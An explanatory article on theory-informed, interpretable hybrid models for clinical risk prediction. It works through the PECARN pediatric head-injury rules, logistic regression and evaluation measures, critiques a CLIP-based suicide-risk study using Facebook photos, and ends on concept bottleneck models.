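# Theory-informed, interpretable hybrid models for clinical risk prediction, and the trade-off between accuracy and explanation

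## What a clinical risk model does, and what "theory" and "interpretable" mean

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a condition or will develop it. Physicians have written hundreds of such models by hand, many short enough to work out on paper. Newer models learn from large collections of patient records, and some contain so many learned numbers that nobody can follow how they arrive at an answer. Hybrid models combine the two approaches. Knowledge already accepted in the field, such as a theory of suicide, a physiological equation or a list of known risk factors, determines one part of the model, and data determine the rest. People who build hybrids usually want good predictions from limited data and a calculation that a clinician can read. Researchers disagree about whether making the calculation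 readable reduces accuracy.

### From a probability to a decision

When a child comes to an emergency department after a fall, a computed tomography (CT) scan would show a brain injury, which can be fatal if missed, but it would also expose the child to radiation. *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), which followed 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario, reported that one head scan delivers a radiation dose of 13.7 milligray. Children who had accumulated 30 milligray, a little more than two such scans, had 1.76 times the blood-cancer risk of unexposed children. The absolute harm is small, at about 26 extra cancers per 10,000 children by age 21 among those exposed to at least 30 milligray.

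Serious brain injuries are rare among children who come to hospital with a head injury. *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (2009) covered 42,412 children in 25 North American emergency departments. Doctors scanned 35.3% of the children, and 0.9% of all the children had an important brain injury. The study defined this as an injury that led to death, neurosurgery, more than a day on a breathing tube or at least two nights in hospital. From these data the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) derived two short rules, one for children under two and one for older children. The rule for older children has six warning signs: altered mental status, loss of consciousness, vomiting, a severe mechanism of injury, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, and severe headache.

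The rule advises against a scan when a child has none of the signs, and advises one when a child has either of the two high-risk signs (altered mental status and the skull fracture). For children in between, the decision depends on the doctor's experience and the parents' wishes, and here a probability helps. *Effect of the Head Computed Tomography Choice Decision Aid* (Hess, Homme and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with 172 clinicians and 971 children in this middle group. For half of the clinicians, a coordinator worked out each child's risk from the PECARN data and put it on a sheet for the clinician to discuss with the parents. Those parents answered more questions about the choice correctly (6.2 out of 10, against 5.3) and felt less torn over it, but the share of children scanned did not fall.

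To act on a probability, someone has to choose a threshold, the level of risk at which the intervention becomes worthwhile. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) insist that this choice is medical, not statistical, because it sets how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to 9 false alarms per true case, and a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19. In general, a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case, so a doctor who scans every child with a risk of 1% or more accepts up to 99.

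### Logistic regression by hand

The standard way to get such a probability is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, fitted a model of this kind to the notes of children with head injuries. Three of its five inputs are enough to show the arithmetic. Each is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no:

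log-odds = −5 + 1.58 × (lost consciousness) + 0.73 × (altered mental status) − 0.22 × (normal gait)

The three weights are theirs, but the starting value of −5, called the intercept, is made up for this example. The example leaves out headache and head trauma, which have small weights (0.25 and 0.08).

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The detour has a purpose: a weighted sum can come out as any number at all, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Converting back takes one step:

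probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A child who blacked out but is now alert and walking normally scores −5 + 1.58 − 0.22 = −3.64, which gives a probability of 2.6%. A child who walks normally, did not black out and does not seem confused scores −5.22, or 0.5%. A child who blacked out, seems confused and cannot walk normally scores −2.69, or 6.4%. With a threshold of 1%, the doctor scans the first and third children; with a threshold of 5%, only the third.

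Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. A weight of 1.58 therefore multiplies the odds of injury by e^1.58, about 4.9, whatever the other answers are, and a normal gait multiplies them by 0.8. Anyone can check these effects against clinical experience. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the outcomes recorded in the data as probable as possible.

### Counting right and wrong answers

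Once a threshold or rule has split patients into two groups, four counts describe how well it worked. Holmes, Yen and colleagues tested the PECARN rules on new patients in six emergency departments between 2016 and 2021, in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*. Their counts for children aged two and over give all four when combined with the group total of 14,352. That total comes from *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary by NICHD, the US child-health institute that funded the work.

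| Children aged 2 and over | Important brain injury | No important brain injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (at least one sign) | 168 | 8,167 | 8,335 |
| Not flagged (no signs) | 2 | 6,015 | 6,017 |
| Total | 170 | 14,182 | 14,352 |

Sensitivity is the share of injured children whom the rule flags (168 of 170, or 98.8%). Specificity is the share of uninjured children whom it does not flag (6,015 of 14,182, or 42%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have an important injury (168 of 8,335, or 2.0%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged children who are uninjured (6,015 of 6,017, or 99.97%). The two injured children the rule missed were admitted to hospital for observation, and neither needed neurosurgery.

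These measures are easy to confuse. The NICHD summary presents 6,015 out of 6,017 as the share of uninjured children that the rule identified, but that figure is the negative predictive value. The rule cleared fewer than half of the uninjured children.

The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* list two earlier validations of the same rule, with similarly low positive predictive values of 2.2% and 2.0%. The values are low mostly because important injuries are rare. If 20% of the children had important injuries, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 30%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here because the PECARN rule is meant to find the children who can safely skip the scan. A rule that flagged nobody would be right for 98.8% of these children but would miss every injury,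 while the PECARN rule is right for only 43%.

All four measures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher probability than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their 894 patients included 434 with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones, which makes 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it gave the patient with the malignant tumour the higher probability in about 91% of these pairs.

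A decision requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the condition. The crudest check divides the observed number of cases by the predicted number. If a model gave the 14,352 children an average risk of 2.4%, it would predict about 344 injuries. Only 170 occurred, so the ratio would be about 0.5.

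The head-injury weights above show how a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Feng and colleagues started from 400 injured and 400 uninjured children, a sensible way to study a rare outcome. This sampling leaves the weights usable but distorts the intercept, because half of the children in the sample are injured. The intercept would have to fall by about 4.4 to suit a population like the one in the table, where 1.2% of children are injured. AUC and calibration don't account for the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, but another measure, net benefit, does.

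### Readable models, black boxes and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can read, such as the weighted sum above or a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition can serve every field, and describes such models as limited in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what the field already knows. She places them on a spectrum, from models in which a reader can grasp how all the inputs work together to models with only a light restriction, for example that predicted risk must never fall as a certain input rises. More readable models are practical in clinics because doctors can work out a short score at the bedside, and experts can audit it and change it when something looks wrong.

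A black-box model is one that people cannot follow, and Rudin gives two reasons why. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as with most deep neural networks, or its owner may keep it secret. She considers COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, a black box only because it is secret; the published documentation suggests that its formula would be readable. In clinical risk prediction, complexity matters more than secrecy, and the usual examples are neural networks and models that add up hundreds of decision trees.

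A post-hoc explanation is a second calculation, run on a finished black box to explain its output approximately. The best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by whether they explain the model as a whole (global) or one patient's prediction (local). Logistic regression provides both kinds of explanation, since its weights apply to every patient and the terms of one patient's sum explain that patient's result.

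Readable models are easy to confuse with explained ones. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) discusses a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, built from the records of 52,554 patients. Its developers used a simple, readable method to choose 28 inputs, but they deployed a support vector machine, a classifier whose calculation is hard to read. They used SHAP to find that sex, age, sepsis, sedatives and potassium mattered most. Clinicians can read the list of inputs and the SHAP summary, but not the calculation that produces the predicted risk.

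Both routes explain only the model. In the formula fitted to the data, a blackout multiplies the odds by 4.9, but preventing the blackout would not necessarily prevent the injury.

### What counts as theory, and where it can enter

In hybrid models, "theory" broadly means knowledge that a field held before anyone analysed the data at hand. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods that combine such knowledge with data, defines knowledge as validated information about how things relate. The validation can be a scientific experiment or simply the shared experience of specialists, so calling something "theory" does not guarantee strong evidence for it. Four kinds of theory recur in clinical work.

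Psychological theory explains how a mental state or behaviour comes about, for instance which feelings and circumstances turn suicidal thoughts into an attempt. *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning* notes that psychiatry researchers have mostly used theory-based models to understand disorders and data-driven models to design clinical tools. Physiology describes how the body works, sometimes precisely enough to write as equations. Clinical rules are if-then statements that experts maintain by hand, such as the advice to scan any child with altered mental status. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), on dementia care, describes using such rules to keep a system's output in line with accepted standards of care, and machine learning to find patterns in large datasets. A knowledge graph is a network of medical terms joined by labelled relations, such as "drug X treats disease Y".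 *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a survey of these graphs, warns that the accuracy and readability of systems that use a graph depend heavily on how the graph is built.

The literature does not agree on how much use of theory makes a model a hybrid. von Rueden and colleagues treat the choice of inputs as ordinary machine learning and reserve their term for knowledge that enters separately and explicitly. In clinical research that boundary would exclude a great deal, since choosing and building inputs is where theory most often does its work. A fuller list of the places where it can enter has five entries:

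- **Inputs:** theory decides what to measure and which measurements the model receives.
- **Training:** a penalty during fitting discourages answers that conflict with accepted knowledge.
- **Constraints:** a fixed rule forbids certain results, such as a risk that falls as a known danger rises.
- **Structure:** the model's internal layout follows the theory, for example by scoring named symptoms first and computing the risk from those scores.
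- **Equations:** a known law calculates part of the answer, and data supply its unknown quantities.

*Computational approaches to treatment response prediction in major depression* points out that theory can shape a model's inputs before any data exist, when researchers choose a task that probes a mental process already linked to depression. Theory can also guide training through a penalty, which *SEANN* (2025), an application to epidemiology, describes as a balance between fitting the data and respecting known rules.

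None of the five is enough to make a model readable. A neural network trained with a physiological penalty, for example, is a hybrid but still a black box. A model can also be readable without containing any theory, as with a short rule list learned purely from data. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) makes a similar observation about the informed-learning framework, which treats interpretability as a side effect.

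### Two claims about accuracy

One claim is that readable models give up accuracy. Its best-known illustration is a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows performance falling as explainability rises. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) also attributes the claim to Caruana and colleagues, whose study of pneumonia risk is a landmark of readable modelling in medicine and who wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". Zhang and colleagues make a milder claim, that readable models may sacrifice performance "in some settings".

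Rudin, the main proponent of the opposing view, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She holds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, as much clinical data are. She adds that she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

Both can be right about different datasets, and Dziugaite and colleagues use learning theory to show why. Readable models are a subset of all the models a method could choose, so the best readable model can never beat the best model overall. With unlimited data, requiring readability can therefore at best leave accuracy unchanged. With finite data, a model's total error has two parts: the error of the best model available, and the extra error from failing to find that model with the data at hand. Restricting the choice to readable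 models can raise the first part and lower the second. The restriction can even improve predictions if a simple model already comes close to the truth and there are few patients, but it reduces accuracy if the truth is complicated and records are plentiful.

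## Turning a theory into model inputs

To use a theory as a source of model inputs, researchers must turn ideas such as "feeling cut off from other people" into numbers. Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023) did this for suicide risk, using Facebook photographs, in *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models*. Their image network is old by current standards, but the study is still a good example because only a few steps separate the theory from the prediction and they published enough numbers for a reader to check.

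### From a theory of suicide to 24 questions about a photograph

Badian and colleagues started from the interpersonal theory of suicide. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, summarise it as claiming that suicidal behaviour is most likely when three things coincide: thwarted belongingness (feeling that one has no real ties to others), perceived burdensomeness (believing that one is a burden on them) and an acquired capability for suicide, which includes a lowered fear of death. Badian and colleagues also drew on attachment theory, John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth's account of how close bonds and emotions affect each other. They took two themes from this literature, emotions and relationships, and guessed that the photographs people post would show signs of both.

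They then wrote 24 short descriptions in plain English, called queries, and sorted them into nine tasks. The queries within a task are alternatives to one another.

| Photos | Task | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| All | Content | one person; people; an animal; an object; text |
| All | Brightness | dark; bright |
| All | Sentiment | negative feeling; positive feeling |
| One person | Photographer | selfie; taken by someone else |
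| One person | Emotion | sad; happy |
| One person | Age | child; adult; old person |
| Several people | Photographer | selfie; taken by someone else |
| Several people | Emotion | sad; happy |
| Several people | Relationship | family; friends; colleagues; couple |

CLIP, a neural network that learned from 400 million pairs of internet images and captions, did the scoring. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another, and the better the text suits the image, the more alike the two lists are. For each task it turns these similarities, s, into shares that add up to 1:

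share of query j = e^(k × s_j) / (sum of e^(k × s) over all queries in the task)

Here k is a scaling factor that CLIP learned during training. An example stock photo scored 0.67 for "one person", 0.21 for "people", 0.79 for "dark" and 0.99 for "sad person". Each score is relative to the alternatives offered, so four strangers in a lift must be scored as some mixture of family, friends, colleagues and couple, and a neutral face as partly happy and partly sad.

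Queries that did not apply to a photo got a score of zero. The researchers averaged the scores across all the photos each person uploaded over a year, which gave 24 numbers per person, and used logistic regression to turn these into a probability of high suicide risk. The neural network only scores the photos, and the risk comes from a weighted sum of the averages. This design is known as a concept bottleneck model because all the information used to predict risk passes through a small set of named scores.

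Badian and colleagues measured the outcome separately from the Facebook data. They recruited participants on Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks and had them fill in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a well-tested questionnaire with six yes/no items. A "yes" to any of the last four, which cover concrete thoughts such as having a method or a plan, counted as high risk. Many earlier studies had labelled the posts themselves as suicidal or not, so the outcome was derived from the same material as the model's input. According to the supplement, 841 of 2,685 recruits remained after the exclusion of people without a working Facebook account or without photos, people who failed attention checks, and people with fewer than 39 photos. These 841 participants had uploaded 177,220 photos, and 92 participants (10.9%) were at high risk.

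### What the model achieved

The study trained the model on 634 people, tested it on the other 207, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. It compared the model with two others that also ended in a logistic regression but fed it unnamed numbers straight from a neural network. One used ResNet, a common image-recognition network, and the other used the image half of CLIP without any queries. The results are averages over the splits.

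| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (24 named scores) | 0.720 | 51.5% | 82.9% | 29.5% | 93.4% |
| Raw CLIP numbers | 0.696 | 49.3% | 81.8% | 27.2% | 92.9% |
| ResNet numbers | 0.623 | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3% | 92.3% |

An AUC of 0.720 compares well with the 0.56 to 0.58 cited for fifty years of suicide prediction from conventional risk factors, but the result looks more modest when converted to numbers of people. A test set of 207 contains about 23 people at high risk. The hybrid model flags 12 of them and misses 11. It also flags 31 of the 184 others, so roughly 28% of the flagged people are at high risk (the published 29.5% is an average of each split's own percentage). Raw CLIP finds 11 of the 23 with 33 false alarms, and ResNet finds 12 with 53. By this count, using named, theory-based inputs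 instead of the same network's raw output finds one more high-risk person and avoids two false alarms.

The share of people at high risk matters even more than the choice of model. The paper notes that people who do paid online tasks report more mental health problems than the public, so a platform that screened all its users would have a much smaller share of high-risk people. If 1% of 10,000 users were at high risk, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 52 of those 100 users and 1,693 of the other 9,900. Its positive predictive value would fall to 3%, with 33 false alarms for every real case flagged. An unflagged user would have a 99.4% chance of not being at high risk, compared with 99% before the photos were screened. A flag this weak could justify showing someone a helpline number, but would hardly justify a call from the police.

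### How certain the comparison is

Badian and colleagues report that the hybrid beat raw CLIP (t = 11.4) and ResNet (t = 44.3), both with p < 0.0001. These tests treat the 1,000 splits as independent experiments, but every split reuses the same 841 people. On average, two random training sets of 634 people have about 478 in common. Running 10,000 splits would have roughly tripled the t-statistics without adding any participants.

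The confidence interval for the AUC, 0.716 to 0.724, has the same flaw. It measures the precision of the average over many splits of this sample, and gives very little information about how the model would do on other people. Its width implies that the AUC in individual test sets varied with a standard deviation of about 0.065. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, applied to 92 high-risk people and 749 others, gives an interval of about 0.66 to 0.78. The uncertainty about the gap between the hybrid and raw CLIP is smaller than that because both scored the same people, but a gap of 0.024 could still easily be due to chance.

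Even if the gap is real, it would not show that the theory caused it. Each training set had only about 69 high-risk people, and the regression had hundreds of inputs with raw CLIP but 24 with the hybrid. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis suggests that, with so few cases, a more restricted model can perform better simply because there is less to estimate. Testing 24 queries unrelated to suicide, or dropping the emotion and relationship queries from the hybrid, would have isolated the theory's contribution, but the study included neither test.

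Age may also explain part of the result. The high-risk participants were younger than the others (32.7 versus 37.2 years on average) and earned about $13,000 a year less. By the paper's own method of converting between AUCs and differences in averages, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.61, almost as high as ResNet's. Photographs contain a lot of information about a person's age, so the model may be detecting youth as well as distress. A model with only age and income as inputs would have been an easy and informative baseline.

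Badian and colleagues make a smaller mistake when they write that high values of their calibration error mean better calibration. Zero is perfect. Their hybrid's value of 0.041 is low, but a model that gave everybody a risk of 11% would also score close to zero.

### Reading the coefficients

The weights that Badian and colleagues published belong to a different model from the one that scored 0.720. They compared the average of each of the 24 scores between the high-risk group and the rest and found 17 differences. They dropped six scores that mirrored others (the scores for "happy person" and "sad person" carry the same information) and fitted a new regression with the remaining 11 to the full sample. Choosing inputs because they differ in a sample and then testing them on the same sample makes the p-values too small. The AUC of 0.720 doesn't have this problem, because that model used all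 24 scores and they tested it on people outside the training set.

The Wald statistic in the table tests whether a weight differs from zero. It is calculated by dividing the weight by its standard error and squaring the result, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The last column is recalculated from the published weights and standard errors.

| Score | High risk | Others | Weight | Standard error | Wald, published | Wald, recalculated |
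|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.517 | 0.072 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Dark photo | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.353 | 0.1258 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Selfie, several people | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.301 | 0.0435 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Sad person | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.230 | 0.0644 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| Child | 0.56 | 0.49 | −0.161 | 0.0751 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Selfie, one person | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.157 | 0.0839 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
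| Friends | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.140 | 0.0450 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Old person | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.130 | 0.0451 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Sad people | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.120 | 0.1280 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Family | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.036 | 0.0587 | 23.1 | 0.4 |
| People in photo | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.031 | 0.0498 | 48.8 | 0.4 |

The Wald statistics match the weights and standard errors in eight rows, allowing for rounding, but not in the rows for "family", "people" and "child". The preprint, *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (2023), has the same figures, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce the mismatch. Moving the decimal point in the weights does not fix it. Either the weights and standard errors in these rows are wrong or the Wald statistics are, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

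This matters because the authors conclude that people at high risk showed more negative emotion and less belonging. The results still support the claim about emotion. Negative feeling, dark photos and sad solo portraits all have positive weights with consistent statistics, although the group photos of high-risk people scored as less sad than those of the others. The claim about belonging relied on the negative weights for "family" and "people", but if the published weights and standard errors are right, neither differs detectably from zero (p is about 0.5 for both). The remaining evidence for that claim is the difference in averages, which is not adjusted for the other inputs.

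High-risk people had a higher "friends" score, contrary to the hypothesis, as the authors acknowledge. The four relationship scores add up to a fixed total, and the high-risk group's friends score is higher by 0.04, the same amount by which its family score is lower. These may be one difference rather than two. The high-risk group is several years younger, which could explain why it has more photos with friends and fewer with family, whether or not its members felt alone.

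The paper also treats selfies and photos of old people as possible signs of loneliness. But the weight for solo selfies is negative, and the clearly positive selfie weight is for photos of several people. The "old person" score may not even measure age. Among the high-risk group's solo photos, the child and old-person scores add up to 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for "adult". (These averages must leave out the zeros for photos to which a query did not apply, since solo and group photos would otherwise add up to more than all the photos.) The same solo photos scored 0.66 for being selfies, and selfies by people in their early thirties should mostly show adults. CLIP's scores for the age queries therefore probably do not measure age, in which case their weights mean little, however readable the formula is.

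A clinician also could not use the table to calculate a patient's risk, because it omits the intercept and the scale of the inputs is unclear. If the inputs are on CLIP's scale of 0 to 1, the gap in negative feeling between the two groups would raise the odds of high risk by only 4%.

### How the tool narrowed the theory

According to their supplement, Badian and colleagues also wrote queries for risk factors published by bodies such as the World Health Organization, including earlier suicide attempts, drug abuse and psychiatric diagnoses. These queries did poorly both when CLIP scored the photos and when the researchers looked at the photos themselves, probably because people rarely post such things. That left only emotions and relationships as inputs.

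Two of the interpersonal theory's three parts, perceived burdensomeness and acquired capability, thus have no query of their own. The third, thwarted belongingness, does, but *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* describes the findings on it as mixed and generally weaker than those on burdensomeness. In *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, which put both into one statistical model, only burdensomeness was independently associated with suicidal behaviour. Photos can show who someone spends time with, but it's hard to imagine one that shows the belief that their family would be better off without them. Because the model covers only the part of the theory that photos can show, its poor performance would be little evidence against the theory.

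### A procedure for scoring constructs

Psychologists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as belongingness, a construct. Filling the gaps in Badian and colleagues' method gives a general procedure in which researchers choose the constructs, phrase the queries, check the scores against human ratings, and freeze everything before fitting the risk model. Language models and newer vision-language models, which take images and text together, now do the scoring in most such work.

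The choice of constructs depends on both what the evidence supports and what the data can contain. Shimgekar and colleagues, working with 59,607 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, could cover all three parts of the interpersonal theory. They split belongingness into loneliness and a lack of reciprocal love, and burdensomeness into self-hate and the sense of being a liability. They first trained their self-hate classifier on hate speech, which they concede has no direct link to self-hate, because its words and phrases about hate in general gave them a starting point. In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues followed a Dutch team that asked clinicians which factors predict suicide. The team found that patients' medical records didn't contain the psychosocial factors in a usable form,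 so it had to construct them. Some researchers use language models to help choose inputs. For *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, a language model searched a database of about seven million publications for features of everyday surroundings that studies had linked to mood and stress and that a model might recognise in participants' own photos. In HACHI, the system behind Feng and colleagues' head-injury formula, a language model proposes inputs from clinical notes for experts to review.

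The next step is wording, where small changes matter. Badian and colleagues warn that CLIP can give "a bright image" and "the image is bright" different scores. Language models can handle much more detailed questions. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* uses 23 of them on interview transcripts: eight on clinical symptoms, five on patterns of language and ten on distorted ways of thinking. Each symptom question asks how much the participant expresses something, such as feeling tired or having little energy. A simpler option is a yes/no answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 marked each behaviour, such as exercise or conflict with parents, as 1 if a transcript of Chinese speech contained it and 0 if not. The definition of the construct is worth testing separately. In *Beyond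 the Flag* (2026), the researchers held the language model fixed, changed only how the instructions defined suicide risk, and then checked that the effect was not limited to one company's models.

Badian and colleagues mostly skipped the check against human ratings. They adjusted their queries on ten photos from the internet until the results looked satisfactory, and they report no comparison between CLIP's scores and people's judgements of the Facebook photos. Even a few hundred photos with human labels would have revealed the problem with the age queries. Newer models make this step more promising. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the vision-language model GPT-4V rate 138 social features in 468 images and 234 videos from films. They compared its ratings with those of 2,254 people and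 judged it human-like at rating individual features. But film scenes, unlike most family snapshots, are staged so that viewers can read them.

Scoring psychological constructs in ordinary writing is harder. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find 24 psychosocial factors, 19 that raise suicide risk and five that protect against it, in 1,635 social media posts by 153 people. The average F1 across the factors, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.556. A model would score about that if it found 56% of the real instances of a factor and 56% of the instances it reported were correct. On the simpler task of sorting posts into four levels of risk, their system reached a weighted F1 of 0.809. The system does not use the 24 factors to predict the risk level, so they do not explain its prediction. If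 a hybrid model did compute risk from factor scores this noisy, the noise would carry over into its weights.

A score can also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* compares a language model's ratings of people's diaries with clinical interviews. The correlation was 0.54 for negative affectivity, a tendency to feel bad, but only 0.32 for disinhibition, or impulsiveness. The model's disinhibition score correlated more strongly, at 0.50, with the clinicians' ratings of negative affectivity. Anyone who used that score in a risk model and interpreted its weight as the effect of impulsiveness would largely be describing negative affectivity.

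Experts' approval of a model's output is weaker evidence for it than agreement with ratings they made independently. In a blinded test in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, a psychiatrist and two psychologists preferred a language model's description of a transcript to one based on word counts in 83.7% of 312 decisions. But the researchers had picked the transcripts on which the two methods disagreed most, and a preferred description can still be wrong. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* uses a stricter design. Four experts and a language model each scored the same 16 suicide-risk items in 100 transcripts from a German crisis chat service, so the researchers could compare the model's disagreement with the experts to the experts' disagreement with one another.

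Freezing means nobody changes the wording, the scoring model or the cut-offs after seeing how the scores relate to the outcome. Badian and colleagues rightly adjusted their queries on outside photos, so the Facebook data did not influence the adjustments. Hu and colleagues set the cut-off for each factor without using the posts on which they then tested it. With commercial language models, freezing also requires a record of the exact version, because a company can update a model without changing the model's name, and the update can shift every score.

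The last step is to fit the weights on one group of people and test them on another. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 2.5 million phone screenshots from 70 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour for *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*. Their models, which learned directly from the screenshots without theory-based inputs, reached an AUC of 0.83 on later data from the same people but about 0.50, chance level, on new people. A simple word list reached 0.62 on the new people. Badian and colleagues split their sample by person, so their 0.720 isn't inflated by testing on people the model was trained on. Jacobucci and colleagues also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling participants, which avoids the false precision of the 1,000 splits.

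Of the theory-scored models, SAIPH has the best record on new people. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* introduced it in 2020. It uses neural networks to score tweets for burden, loneliness, hopelessness, stress, insomnia, depression and anxiety, and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to combine the scores. Its AUC was 0.88 on a separate set of Twitter users. *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* tested it on two new groups who had answered questionnaires about suicidal thoughts, 159 students and 307 participants in a COVID-19 survey, and found AUCs from 0.71 to 0.87. SAIPH includes burden, the construct that could not be scored from photographs, but its random forest is much harder to interpret than 24 weights. SR-BERT, a language model that Yeshayahu, Izmaylov and colleagues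 trained on crisis-hotline chats, instead uses theory during training, through a lexicon of risk factors.

Few studies in this area go as far as SAIPH's. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 models that use psychological inputs and judged 13 to have a high risk of bias and five an unclear risk. Some of the AUCs above 0.90 came from balanced or hand-picked samples, where suicidal people are far more common than in real life. The reviewers rated the Facebook photo study's risk of bias unclear and had high concern about whether its sample resembles the people a real tool would screen. They rated its statistical analysis low-risk, which seems generous given the overlapping splits and the three rows of coefficients that do not add up.

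## Finding inputs in clinical notes with language models and experts

Badian and colleagues used a theory to choose which questions to ask about a photograph. Hospital notes contain answers to far more questions than any theory or guideline lists. Smoking alone could be recorded as whether the patient smokes now, has ever smoked or is trying to stop, and each version may predict the outcome differently. Several research teams now use language models to search the notes for useful questions and answer them. One system, HACHI, also has clinicians criticise the result after each attempt. All of these systems produce concept bottleneck models, the design used in the Facebook study.

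### Two functions in a row

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define such a model as two functions. An encoder, g, turns the raw input x (an X-ray, say, or a note) into a short list of concept scores. A second function, f, turns those scores into the prediction:

predicted outcome = f(g(x))

In the head-injury formula, x is a child's notes, g(x) is five answers taken from them, and f computes the risk as a weighted sum of those answers, so nothing else in the notes can affect the result.

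Training requires examples with a known input x, known true concept values c and a known outcome y. In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true c. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from the scores that g produces, mistakes included. Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising one sum:

error in predicting y + λ × error in predicting c

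λ sets how much the concepts matter during training. When λ is near zero, the model is an ordinary black box that can fill the concept slots with anything useful. When λ is very large, the result approaches sequential training.

When f and g are trained independently, f first receives g's noisy scores when the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as a weakness of independent training and sequential training as a compromise. Joint training has a different weakness, concept leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed that the scores can carry information about the outcome that their names do not suggest.

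Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten features such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 bird photographs, where it chose among 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
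| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

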